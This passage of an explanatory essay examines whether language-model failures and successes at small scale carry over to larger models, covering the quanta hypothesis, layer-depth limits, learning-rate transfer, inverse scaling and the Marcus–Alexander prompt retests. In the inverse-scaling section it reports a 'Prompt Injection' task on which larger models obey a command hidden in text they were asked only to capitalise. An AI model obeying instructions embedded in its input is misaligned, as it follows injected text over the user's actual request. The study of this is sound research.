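
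No single check works for every task. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, so even if a small model's partial success predicts improvement at arithmetic, it may not predict improvement at translation.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some abilities appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests how both could happen. It supposes that predicting text depends on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

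They also assume that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law. If we number them from most to least often used, the kth one helps with a fraction p_k of predictions:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

The loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta then exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to n^−α. Models learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills, and each has so little effect on the average loss, that the loss falls smoothly.

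If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models. With that value, doubling the number of skills would reduce the loss above the floor by less than 6%. This fits Gwern's argument that a small improvement in loss can hide a lot of learning. A model also needs to see enough examples of a skill to learn it, so reaching twice as far down the list would take slightly more than twice as much data.

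The researchers tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks. In each one, a network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They made some tasks much more common than others, so that the first appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of how common they were. Performance on each task improved abruptly, but average loss followed a power law.

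This gives some support to people who blame failures on size, since a model may lack a skill only because the skill is rare and the model has learned only more common ones. It also suggests why some small models show partial success and others don't. A prediction that depends on many quanta should improve gradually as the model learns them, while one that depends on a single quantum may not improve until the model learns it. Michaud and colleagues found both patterns in the Pythia models, though gradual improvement was more typical.

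However, the researchers built the artificial problem to fit their assumptions, and real text is messier. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for treating skills as independent when some build on others. For example, a model can't do long multiplication without addition, however often long multiplication appears in its training text. The paper also notes that when researchers search for quanta in real models, they often find ones that don't match any skill a person would recognise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the hypothesis predicts the effect of adding parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

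No one can yet use it to predict when a particular skill will appear, because that would require knowing how often the skill is useful in the training text and how many more common skills come before it. Without those figures, someone could explain any failure by saying that the skill is further down the list.

### Failures that size should not cure

A flat score alone doesn't show that a design can't do a task. When GPT-3 failed a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training on next-word prediction. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance without that change, once it reached 540 billion parameters. But GPT-3 may not have been too small either, since Gwern reported that better prompts also helped. To rule out size as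 the cause, we need to know what the design or the training prevents a model from doing.

A small model can fail because it has too few layers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. A layer can do many calculations at once, but when each calculation needs the result of the previous one, they have to happen in successive layers. For example, a model that is given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, and has to output immediately where each cup ends up, will run out of layers if the list is long enough.

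*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and answers without writing anything first, it can solve only problems in a class called AC0, which doesn't include keeping track of the cups. AC0 consists of problems that a network with a reasonable number of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input.

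Writing out the steps removes this limit, because the model can read each intermediate result back in and continue from there. With T written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on problems of this kind. Even fairly shallow ones succeeded when they wrote out the steps, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed. The number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the length.

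The steps have to contain something useful, too. When Wei and colleagues had a LaMDA model write a row of dots before answering GSM8K problems, it scored 6.4%, about the same as when it answered directly, compared with 14.3% when it wrote real steps.

These proofs describe what happens as problems get longer while the number of layers stays the same. They don't show that a model will fail on a problem of any particular length. A larger model may fail only on longer problems, especially if it has more layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that widening the layers can't practically overcome the limit, assuming some widely believed conjectures about computation. Adding layers is much more efficient. For some problems, each doubling of the input's length requires only a fixed number of extra layers. So whether a larger model would succeed can depend on whether it has more layers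 or only wider ones.

Other problems can easily look like a shortage of layers. The success rate of OpenAI's Codex fell by a factor of two or three with each operation added to a programming problem, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* attributes to the limit on calculations in a single pass. But a model that got each operation right a third to a half of the time would produce the same pattern, as in the ten-token example. GPT-3 could not do parity problems, yet Li and colleagues found that a single-layer transformer can learn them if it is trained on them. GPT-3 had many more layers, so it probably failed for some other reason.

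A language model receives words as tokens, each an entry in a numbered list. If "straw" is a single token, the input doesn't show that it contains an "r", no matter how many parameters the model has.

A model can still learn how a token is spelled from dictionaries, spelling mistakes and text that discusses letters. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models became able to unscramble words at around the same size as they became able to do short sums. Size can therefore help a model compensate, though changing the tokens would be a more direct solution. To check whether tokens are the problem, a tester can put spaces between the letters and ask again. If the same model now succeeds, it already had the skill but lacked access to the letters.

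A model may also fail because its training didn't include or reward the skill. Skalse's network was trained only on odd numbers and didn't learn to copy even ones. Training a bigger network on the same numbers wouldn't reward it for copying even ones either. Rare skills in a limited collection of text raise a similar problem. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta hypothesis to argue that repeating the same text doesn't create new examples of rare skills, so beyond some point a larger model has little more to learn from it.

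Better data can make an ability appear sooner without any change in size. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA model family that differed only in their training text. The second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same sample of text for both. They predicted this from the 3-billion-parameter models alone. A critic who had seen only the first version might have blamed its failures on size, when different training text would have fixed some of them.

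Sometimes training rewards the wrong answer. If people often repeat a popular myth, a model that predicts text well will repeat it too, and a larger model may do so more reliably. This is one way inverse scaling can arise. But even in these cases, it is hard to be certain in advance that larger models will fail. TruthfulQA tests whether models answer questions truthfully, using questions that GPT-3 got wrong. No size of GPT-3 beat chance on it, but the largest version of Gopher beat chance by more than 20 percentage points.

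The table shows what we would expect to find in each case, assuming the training method stays the same and the researchers have already tried several prompts.

| Cause of the failure | What to look for in the small model | What to expect from a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Every part of a long answer must be right | Many correct tokens; an occasional correct answer in a large number of samples | Steady improvement per token, then a rapid rise in whole answers |
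| The model hasn't yet learned a rare skill | Sometimes nothing; light further training may help | The skill appears if parameters and data both increase |
| Training missed the skill by chance | Other models of the same size succeed | Success becomes more common |
| Too few layers to answer in one pass | Success on short problems; written steps help with long ones | Extra layers allow longer problems; extra width does little |
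| Tokens hide the letters | Success when the letters are spaced out | Some improvement, but different tokens would help more |
| The training text lacks the skill | No better than chance until trained on suitable examples | No improvement unless the new data includes the skill |
| Training rewards a wrong answer | A consistent preference for that answer | Little improvement, or worse results |

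## When a small model's success does not carry over to larger ones

People who blame a small model's failure on its size usually have to defend that claim. Developers who scale up a design because it worked in a small model seldom have to defend the decision, although they are also assuming something about how results change with size. The assumption is fairly natural for abilities, since we might expect a larger model to keep whatever a smaller one can do. It is less natural for comparisons between designs, because both will probably improve with scale, and the one that did worse in small models may improve faster.

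### Crossing curves

Suppose a developer is choosing between two training methods, and the loss of each follows a power law in compute, C:

Method A: L = 2.0 × C^(−0.05)

Method B: L = 2.5 × C^(−0.07)

| Compute (C) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.811 | A |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 1.541 | A |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.312 | A |
| 100,000 | 1.125 | 1.117 | B |
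| 1,000,000 | 1.002 | 0.950 | B |

The curves cross where C^0.02 = 2.5/2.0 = 1.25, which is near C = 70,000. A developer who tests both methods at C = 1,000 will correctly find that A is better at that scale, but choosing A will give them a worse model at C = 1,000,000.

Testing at several sizes gives some warning, because A's lead shrinks from 0.22 to 0.13 to 0.05 over the first three rows. But the size at which the lead will disappear is hard to predict. If B's exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.07, the curves would cross near 2.9 million, and A would still be the right choice at a million. Small errors in measuring loss also matter a lot when curves are this flat. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in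 compute.

Method A, like the method with hand-written grammar rules mentioned earlier, starts ahead and then improves more slowly. Roughly the same thing happened in machine translation, where systems with hand-designed features did better than neural networks while data and computing power were scarce, then fell behind once both were plentiful.

A built-in assumption holds a large model back when it is wrong about some of the data and the model could have learned the truth without it. Many image-processing networks assume that nearby pixels are related. That assumption does not become a handicap, because it is as true of a billion pictures as of a thousand.

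*On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias* reports that many proposed changes to the transformer don't scale. Yi Tay imagines a tournament in which researchers test every idea at 100 million parameters, drop the worst, then repeat at a billion and ten billion. He rejects this as too expensive. The tournament would also have eliminated method B in an early round.

### Training settings that do not transfer

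Two curves can also appear to cross because the researchers trained the larger models badly, usually by using the wrong learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes an experiment with simple image classifiers whose layers were between 256 and 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate changed about tenfold over that range. The widest network did very badly or failed to train when it used the rate that suited the narrowest one.

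A simple network shows why a learning rate that works at one width may not work at a larger one. The network has one hidden layer of n units, each with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. For an input x, its output is the sum of u × v × x over all the units. Each u starts at a size of about 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first training step adds θ × u to each v, where θ depends on the error but not on n. This adds θ × u² × x to the output for each unit, or about θ × n × x in total. For the same θ and x, the step therefore changes the output 32 times as much in a network 8,192 units wide as in one 256 units wide.

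The maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a set of rules for correcting this. It divides the learning rate of the outgoing weights by n, which cancels the growth, and adjusts the other layers' learning rates and starting values in a similar way. The researchers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

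The rules have limits. *Tensor Programs V* says that settings meant to prevent overfitting don't transfer, and that settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another. The theory covers width. In image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that muP worked well across widths but not when the larger model was also much deeper. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best peak learning rate falls as training gets longer, even with muP, and proposes a separate cube-root rule to correct for this.

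Researchers also disagree about why muP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model. They attribute the transfer after that point to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports good transfer where the assumptions fail. A developer can rely on muP within the range that others have tested, but it is hard to predict where it will stop working until researchers settle why it works.

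Comparisons between optimisers can depend heavily on these settings. An optimiser is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and the usual one for language models is AdamW. Developers of rivals have often claimed a speedup of two, meaning that AdamW needs twice as much training to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast in a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals had a speedup of 1.4 at 100 million parameters and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion.

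Qiu and colleagues attribute this apparent decline with size to the settings. When they scaled the rivals' learning rates with muP and reduced weight decay in proportion to width, the speedup stayed close to 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the speedup quickly vanished. Their explanation is plausible because Wen and colleagues had tuned their smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for their largest. However, Wen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of data per parameter, and Qiu and colleagues used less, so both results may be correct for the conditions tested.

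Some optimisers use only the direction of each suggested change, not its size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that these could beat AdamW when training small models with large batches of text, but not when training a model with 720 million parameters.

### Faults that only larger models expose

A design can also have a fault that does no harm until the model is large. Suppose each layer makes the signal 5% stronger. After 12 layers the signal is 1.8 times as strong, which is harmless. After 126 layers, the number in the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, it would be about 470 times as strong, which could easily make training break down. Modern designs limit this growth by rescaling the signal along the way and letting part of it bypass each layer. A researcher who left out these precautions might see nothing wrong in a small model.

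Information leaks are harder to notice. While a model is learning to predict the next token, a programming mistake can give it a trace of later tokens. This can happen in models made up of many specialised parts called experts. If each expert chooses which tokens in a passage to process, whether it picks the fifth token can depend on whether it preferred the ninth. The way the fifth token is processed then gives the model a faint clue about the ninth.

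Engineers find that a small model often can't use clues from later tokens about the text it is predicting, so it learns to predict text properly. A larger model can learn to use those clues. Its training loss may look excellent, but its output becomes incoherent when it has to write new text, because there are no later tokens to supply the clues. This evidence comes from practical experience, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how a larger model can fail because it is more capable.

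A small model's success can also fail to carry over when the training objective differs from what developers want. At first, getting better at predicting internet text also makes a model better at mathematics, since both require basic language and some of the text is mathematical. Later, much of the remaining improvement in prediction may come from learning things like the habits of particular forums. Mathematical ability may keep improving, but much more slowly than one would expect from the loss.

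Better prediction can also mean repeating people's mistakes, as with the popular myths mentioned earlier. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of OpenAI's Codex, which completes computer programs. Larger versions wrote more correct code whether or not the program contained subtle bugs. But the bugs reduced the larger versions' performance more, relative to their performance on clean code. In programs written by people, bugs often follow other bugs, and the larger models had learned this pattern.

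### Tasks on which larger models do worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find examples of inverse scaling. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, which they tested on several model families, with training compute from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" suggests four causes for larger models doing worse on some tasks. A model may follow text it remembers instead of the prompt, imitate people's mistakes, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt. The table lists some of the tasks and later results from PaLM.

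| Task | Correct behaviour | What larger models tend to do | Results with the largest PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word, as instructed | Complete the saying as usual | Slight recovery, but worse than the smallest PaLM |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Ignore the "not" | Slight recovery, but worse than the smallest PaLM |
| Modus Tollens | Accept that if all John's pets would be dogs and he has no dog, he has no pet | Reject the conclusion | Partial recovery |
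| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by whether it paid off | Strong recovery |
| Prompt Injection | Capitalise a sentence that happens to be a command | Obey the command | Still getting worse |

On several of these tasks, the small models hadn't really succeeded. Their answers on NeQA were close to random, while the larger models were consistently wrong. On Modus Tollens the small models scored nearly 100%, but the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always said yes would get full marks without using any logic. Memo Trap is better evidence that a small model's success can fail to carry over, because most of the small models did better than chance.

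In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can't do either the real task or the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the real one. On NeQA, for example, a model has to understand the rest of the question before missing the "not" can mislead it.

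OpenAI's models showed an even sharper reversal on Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4, although GPT-4 may differ from the others in more than scale. Accuracy also stopped falling steadily with model size on all four remaining tasks when Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt. But on several tasks where accuracy recovered, the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

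Prompt Injection is the clearest example of a small model's success that did not carry over to larger ones. Models got better at the task up to about 10^21 operations, as they learned to copy the pattern of capitalising each sentence. Beyond that, they got better at following instructions and began to obey commands, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves, instead of capitalising them. A developer who had stopped at 10^21 operations would have seen only the improvement. Hindsight Neglect showed the reverse pattern, with performance declining up to GPT-3.5 and improving in the next larger models.

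McKenzie and colleagues found these tasks by offering prize money for examples of inverse scaling, so the 11 winners out of 99 submissions can't be used to estimate how common it is among ordinary tasks. They awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't convincingly show that the failures would matter in practice.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Developers can also give a model more compute by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This doesn't change the model's scale, but people make similar projections about the effects of longer reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions surrounded by irrelevant details. For instance, a model might read that someone has an apple and an orange, then several statements about probability, before having to say how many fruits there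 are. As the models reasoned for longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distracting statements.

The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers asked each question five times, let the model decide how long to reason, and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. A model that is already confused may reason for longer, so confusion could explain both the length and the mistake. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 how much to reason, the same pattern didn't appear. Claude's accuracy fell in both versions of the test, so there is better reason to think the extra reasoning did it some harm.

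The effect wasn't general either. On a similar task with distracting computer code, OpenAI's o3 improved when told to reason for longer. Models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests, and Gema and colleagues found little decline on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The tasks on which larger models do worse are therefore mostly different from those on which longer reasoning hurts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with questions that depend on factual knowledge, which makes sense because a model can't always reason its way to a fact it never learned.

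### How often results transfer

**Performance on tasks.** The 39% figure mentioned earlier comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They looked at graphs of 46 tasks from an earlier study and judged that performance on 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

However, performance got steadily worse on only four of the other 28 tasks. Nine showed no trend, seven were noisy, six changed direction and two improved suddenly. The figure is therefore better evidence that scores are hard to forecast than that larger models often lose abilities.

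Zachary Robertson's *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* (2025) objects that the paper it examines never says how smooth a graph must be to count as predictable. Robertson had OpenAI's o3 sort the same graphs. With a very strict prompt, o3 called only three tasks predictable. With prompts closer to the paper's definition, the counts were 23, 24 and 30, and the last two came from running the same prompt twice. No run counted any of the four declining tasks or the nine without a trend as predictable. People can reasonably disagree about whether the predictable share is nearer a third or two-thirds, but those 13 tasks are evidence against the claim that everything improves smoothly.

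The trend also depends on how researchers run the test. On a set of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while another found a trend using models with a wider range of losses.

**Choices between datasets.** For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better in the largest. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so they were wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs. The largest models used roughly 44 times as much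 compute as the 150-million-parameter ones.

The success rate varied a lot by task. On easy science questions, even very small models could be used to identify the better dataset, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly any could. Some harder tests became usable when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it chose that answer. On two programming tests, this change raised the success rate from little better than guessing to about 80%.

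At each size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* criticises this common practice, because different datasets suit different learning rates and developers will tune the final model for whichever dataset they choose. In a model with 125 million parameters, slightly raising the learning rate reversed which of two versions of a dataset looked better.

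The paper explains this by approximating the effect of one training step on the loss:

change in loss ≈ −a × η + b × η² / 2

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the dataset points the model in a useful direction, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second lowers the loss more (by 0.085 against 0.080). At 0.01, the first lowers it more, because overshooting hardly matters. The researchers therefore suggest comparing datasets at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking closely matched the one from carefully tuned models with a billion parameters (rank correlation above 0.95).

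In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on general text mixed with a small specialised collection, repeating the small collection several times. When that collection was mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 readings of it than with 8, but a model with 80 million did better with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 readings were better by about 0.5 nats, in all 12 pairs of runs, and took half as much training.

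Their explanation is that more training helps at first, but training on the same text too many times makes a model worse at predicting new text of that kind, and the harm grows with model size. If a developer had trained a 520-million-parameter model with the number of passes that was best for an 80-million-parameter one, its loss would have been 0.85 nats higher on medical papers and 2.49 nats higher on court decisions than with the best number tested.

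Using the trend across sizes worked much better. Wang and Kanamori used models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to choose three candidates for each of these two collections. Each set of three included the best of the seven numbers they had originally planned to test, at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Picking the top three from the 80-million-parameter models alone gave worse results at 520 million.

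In *DataDecide*, by contrast, eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the compute they used than ranking the datasets at one size. A likely reason is that the harm from repetition grows predictably with model size, which gives extrapolation a trend to follow. Differences between datasets are often so small that chance variation between runs can hide any trend. Magnusson and colleagues saw many of their curves cross but couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise.

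### Whether successes or failures transfer better

When small models are used to compare two methods or datasets, successes and failures carry over equally often. If the ranking reverses in larger models, neither the winner's success nor the loser's failure has carried over. So if small models choose wrongly between two datasets a fifth of the time, a fifth of the rejections are also mistakes. Developers who scale up the winners and drop the losers are at least treating successes and failures consistently.

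A developer who scales up the wrong method will discover the mistake when the results disappoint, but if a developer drops a method that would have done better at scale, nobody may ever find out. The known record therefore probably contains too few wrongly dropped methods, which is a reason to retest some rejected ideas at larger sizes.

For abilities, a small model's success predicts how larger models will do more reliably than its failure does. Few of the 46 tasks got steadily worse with scale. A contest with prizes collected only 11 that did, and performance on several of those later recovered. Meanwhile, smaller models failed to show many abilities that emerged in larger ones. If a small model does clearly better than chance for reasons that don't depend on its being small, a larger one will usually do at least as well. The main exceptions are tasks where scale also strengthens a competing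 response, such as reciting a familiar saying or obeying a command hidden in the text.

Training settings carry over less reliably, because the best learning rate for a small model can ruin a large one unless developers correct for width, depth and length of training. The size of an advantage carries over less reliably still. A new optimiser that still beats AdamW in a large model may give a smaller speedup there than it did in a small one.

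These measurements mostly come from small models. The studies of datasets, repetition and optimisers all used models with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. Anyone who applies their transfer rates to the largest models is assuming that the rates stay the same at that scale.

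## Whether failures blamed on size went away

When critics publish the exact prompts that a model failed, other people can try them on later models. Gary Marcus published such prompts for GPT-2 in January 2020, and he and Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3 that August. Scott Alexander retested examples from both sets in June 2022. The argument that followed, which included a bet about AI-generated images, is the best-documented test of whether such failures go away, though it covers only 15 text prompts and five image prompts.

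### The prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

GPT-2 made basic mistakes. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. When a prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English".

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to the latest version of GPT-3. He counted five to seven as fixed, depending on how strictly he graded them. He also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

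One doubtful answer from the newer model was that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Alexander defends it, arguing that Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he asked what first language someone from Trenton would most likely have, the model answered English. Another prompt, about keys left in a pub, needed two rewordings before the model answered correctly. The correct answers after rewording are good evidence that the newer model had the ability, but GPT-2 was never asked the reworded questions, so only the original wording allows a fair comparison.

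The second set came from Marcus and Davis's article about GPT-3. Alexander chose six prompts and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6.

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer version in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| You add a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drink it | You die | You take a sip to check the taste | Right |
| A dining table is too wide for a doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
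| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a bathing suit is clean | Wear the bathing suit to court | Wear it, and explain yourself to the court | Half right |
| Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but he has one | Janet buys him a top anyway | Jack "will like a bottom" | Wrong |
| You haven't collected your clothes from the dry cleaner's; where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
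| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | A man founds a cremation association | The ash makes the lemonade more bitter | Right |

Alexander gave the answer to the lawyer question half a point because the model recognised that a bathing suit would normally be inappropriate. Marcus, in his reply, listed it among the examples that had "stood the test of time" because the model still recommended wearing the suit. Marcus and Davis borrowed the question about Jack's top from the computer scientist Eugene Charniak, who used it in 1972.

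Alexander concluded that each of Marcus's examples gets corrected within a year or two. His own scores don't quite support this, since the newer model failed the question about Jack outright. He also stressed that the retests didn't prove Marcus wrong about what the models lacked.

### What a retest of old failures leaves out

Davis objected that Alexander had retested only old failures, so he couldn't find new ones. A test like that makes a model look better even if it hasn't changed.

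Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and that luck in sampling determines which ones. Its developers then release a new version that is exactly as good. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If someone retests only the 40 old failures, the new version will seem to have fixed 24 of them, or 60%. But it also fails 24 questions that the old version got right, so its total score is still 60.

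How much this matters for Alexander's results depends on how reliably the old version failed. If it would have got each of the six questions right 20% of the time on another try, an unchanged model would have less than a 2% chance of getting four or more right. At 60%, the chance would be about 54%. Alexander could have distinguished these cases by running the old version several more times on the same prompts.

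Davis ran a more informative test by giving the newer model the full set of questions from the article. Marcus reports that the improvement was far more modest than Alexander's scores suggested. The model gave fewer wild answers and got some old questions right, but it also failed some that the earlier version had passed. Marcus thinks Alexander's result on the six questions may have been a fluke. He doesn't dispute that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, and the results on the nine prompts are consistent with everything else known about how those two models compare.

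### The image bet

Alexander had also predicted that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly, an ability called compositionality. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model of 2022, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it was likely to put it on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem reflected something fundamental that these systems lacked, and that truly solving it might require solving AI as a whole, so the two bet $100.

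The terms were unusually clear. There were five prompts, each of which named a style and a scene:

1. Stained glass: a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven's mouth holds a key
2. Oil painting: a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a desert, which a child is crossing on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: outer space, where an astronaut holds a fox that has lipstick on
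5. Pixel art: a cathedral, where a farmer holds a basketball that is red

A model would get ten attempts at each prompt and pass that prompt if at least one picture was right in every detail. Alexander would win if the best model available on 1 June 2025 passed three prompts. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reported that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the bet's prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had asked for robots. For the third success, he counted a robot in a small hat as a farmer.

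The data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but they split evenly over the llama because what might have been a bell looked more like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. In a separate comparison, raters preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to Imagen's for two of the five prompts, although Alexander had given DALL-E 2 a score of zero. Alexander withdrew his claim for the time being.

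Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later scores:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

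The test was fairly easy because one good picture in ten was enough to pass. A model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would still pass that prompt about half the time. GPT-4o did much better, getting all five right on the first try. Alexander admits the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were getting some pictures right by coincidence.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won his bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus then asked for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. Alexander himself had found that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick that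 was reading a newspaper and holding a basketball, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

Memorising the published prompts doesn't explain all of the improvement. Marcus also asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and it got the scene right. He calls GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. So the kind of failure that prompted the bet became much less common and took more complicated scenes to produce. Whether it "went away" depends on how many parts of a scene the model must be able to handle, which the bet didn't specify. Marcus predicted that easy counterexamples would still exist at the end of 2027, which is another year away.

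### Later failures that critics called inherent

Critics have since described failures more systematically, with hundreds of test questions instead of a handful of prompts. Three of these failures became well known, and their outcomes have differed.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that a model trained on the statement "A is B" often can't answer the question in the other direction. GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, but when given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time. The failure occurred in models of every size tested. Models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling facts from training in the opposite direction. Other researchers later greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text with the order reversed. Size was therefore not the cause, and the improvement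 didn't require a new model design. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test, because a model's training data may include discussions of the paper.

**Irrelevant details.** *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, altered the school maths problems in GSM8K. One version added a clause that did not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers suggested that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning.

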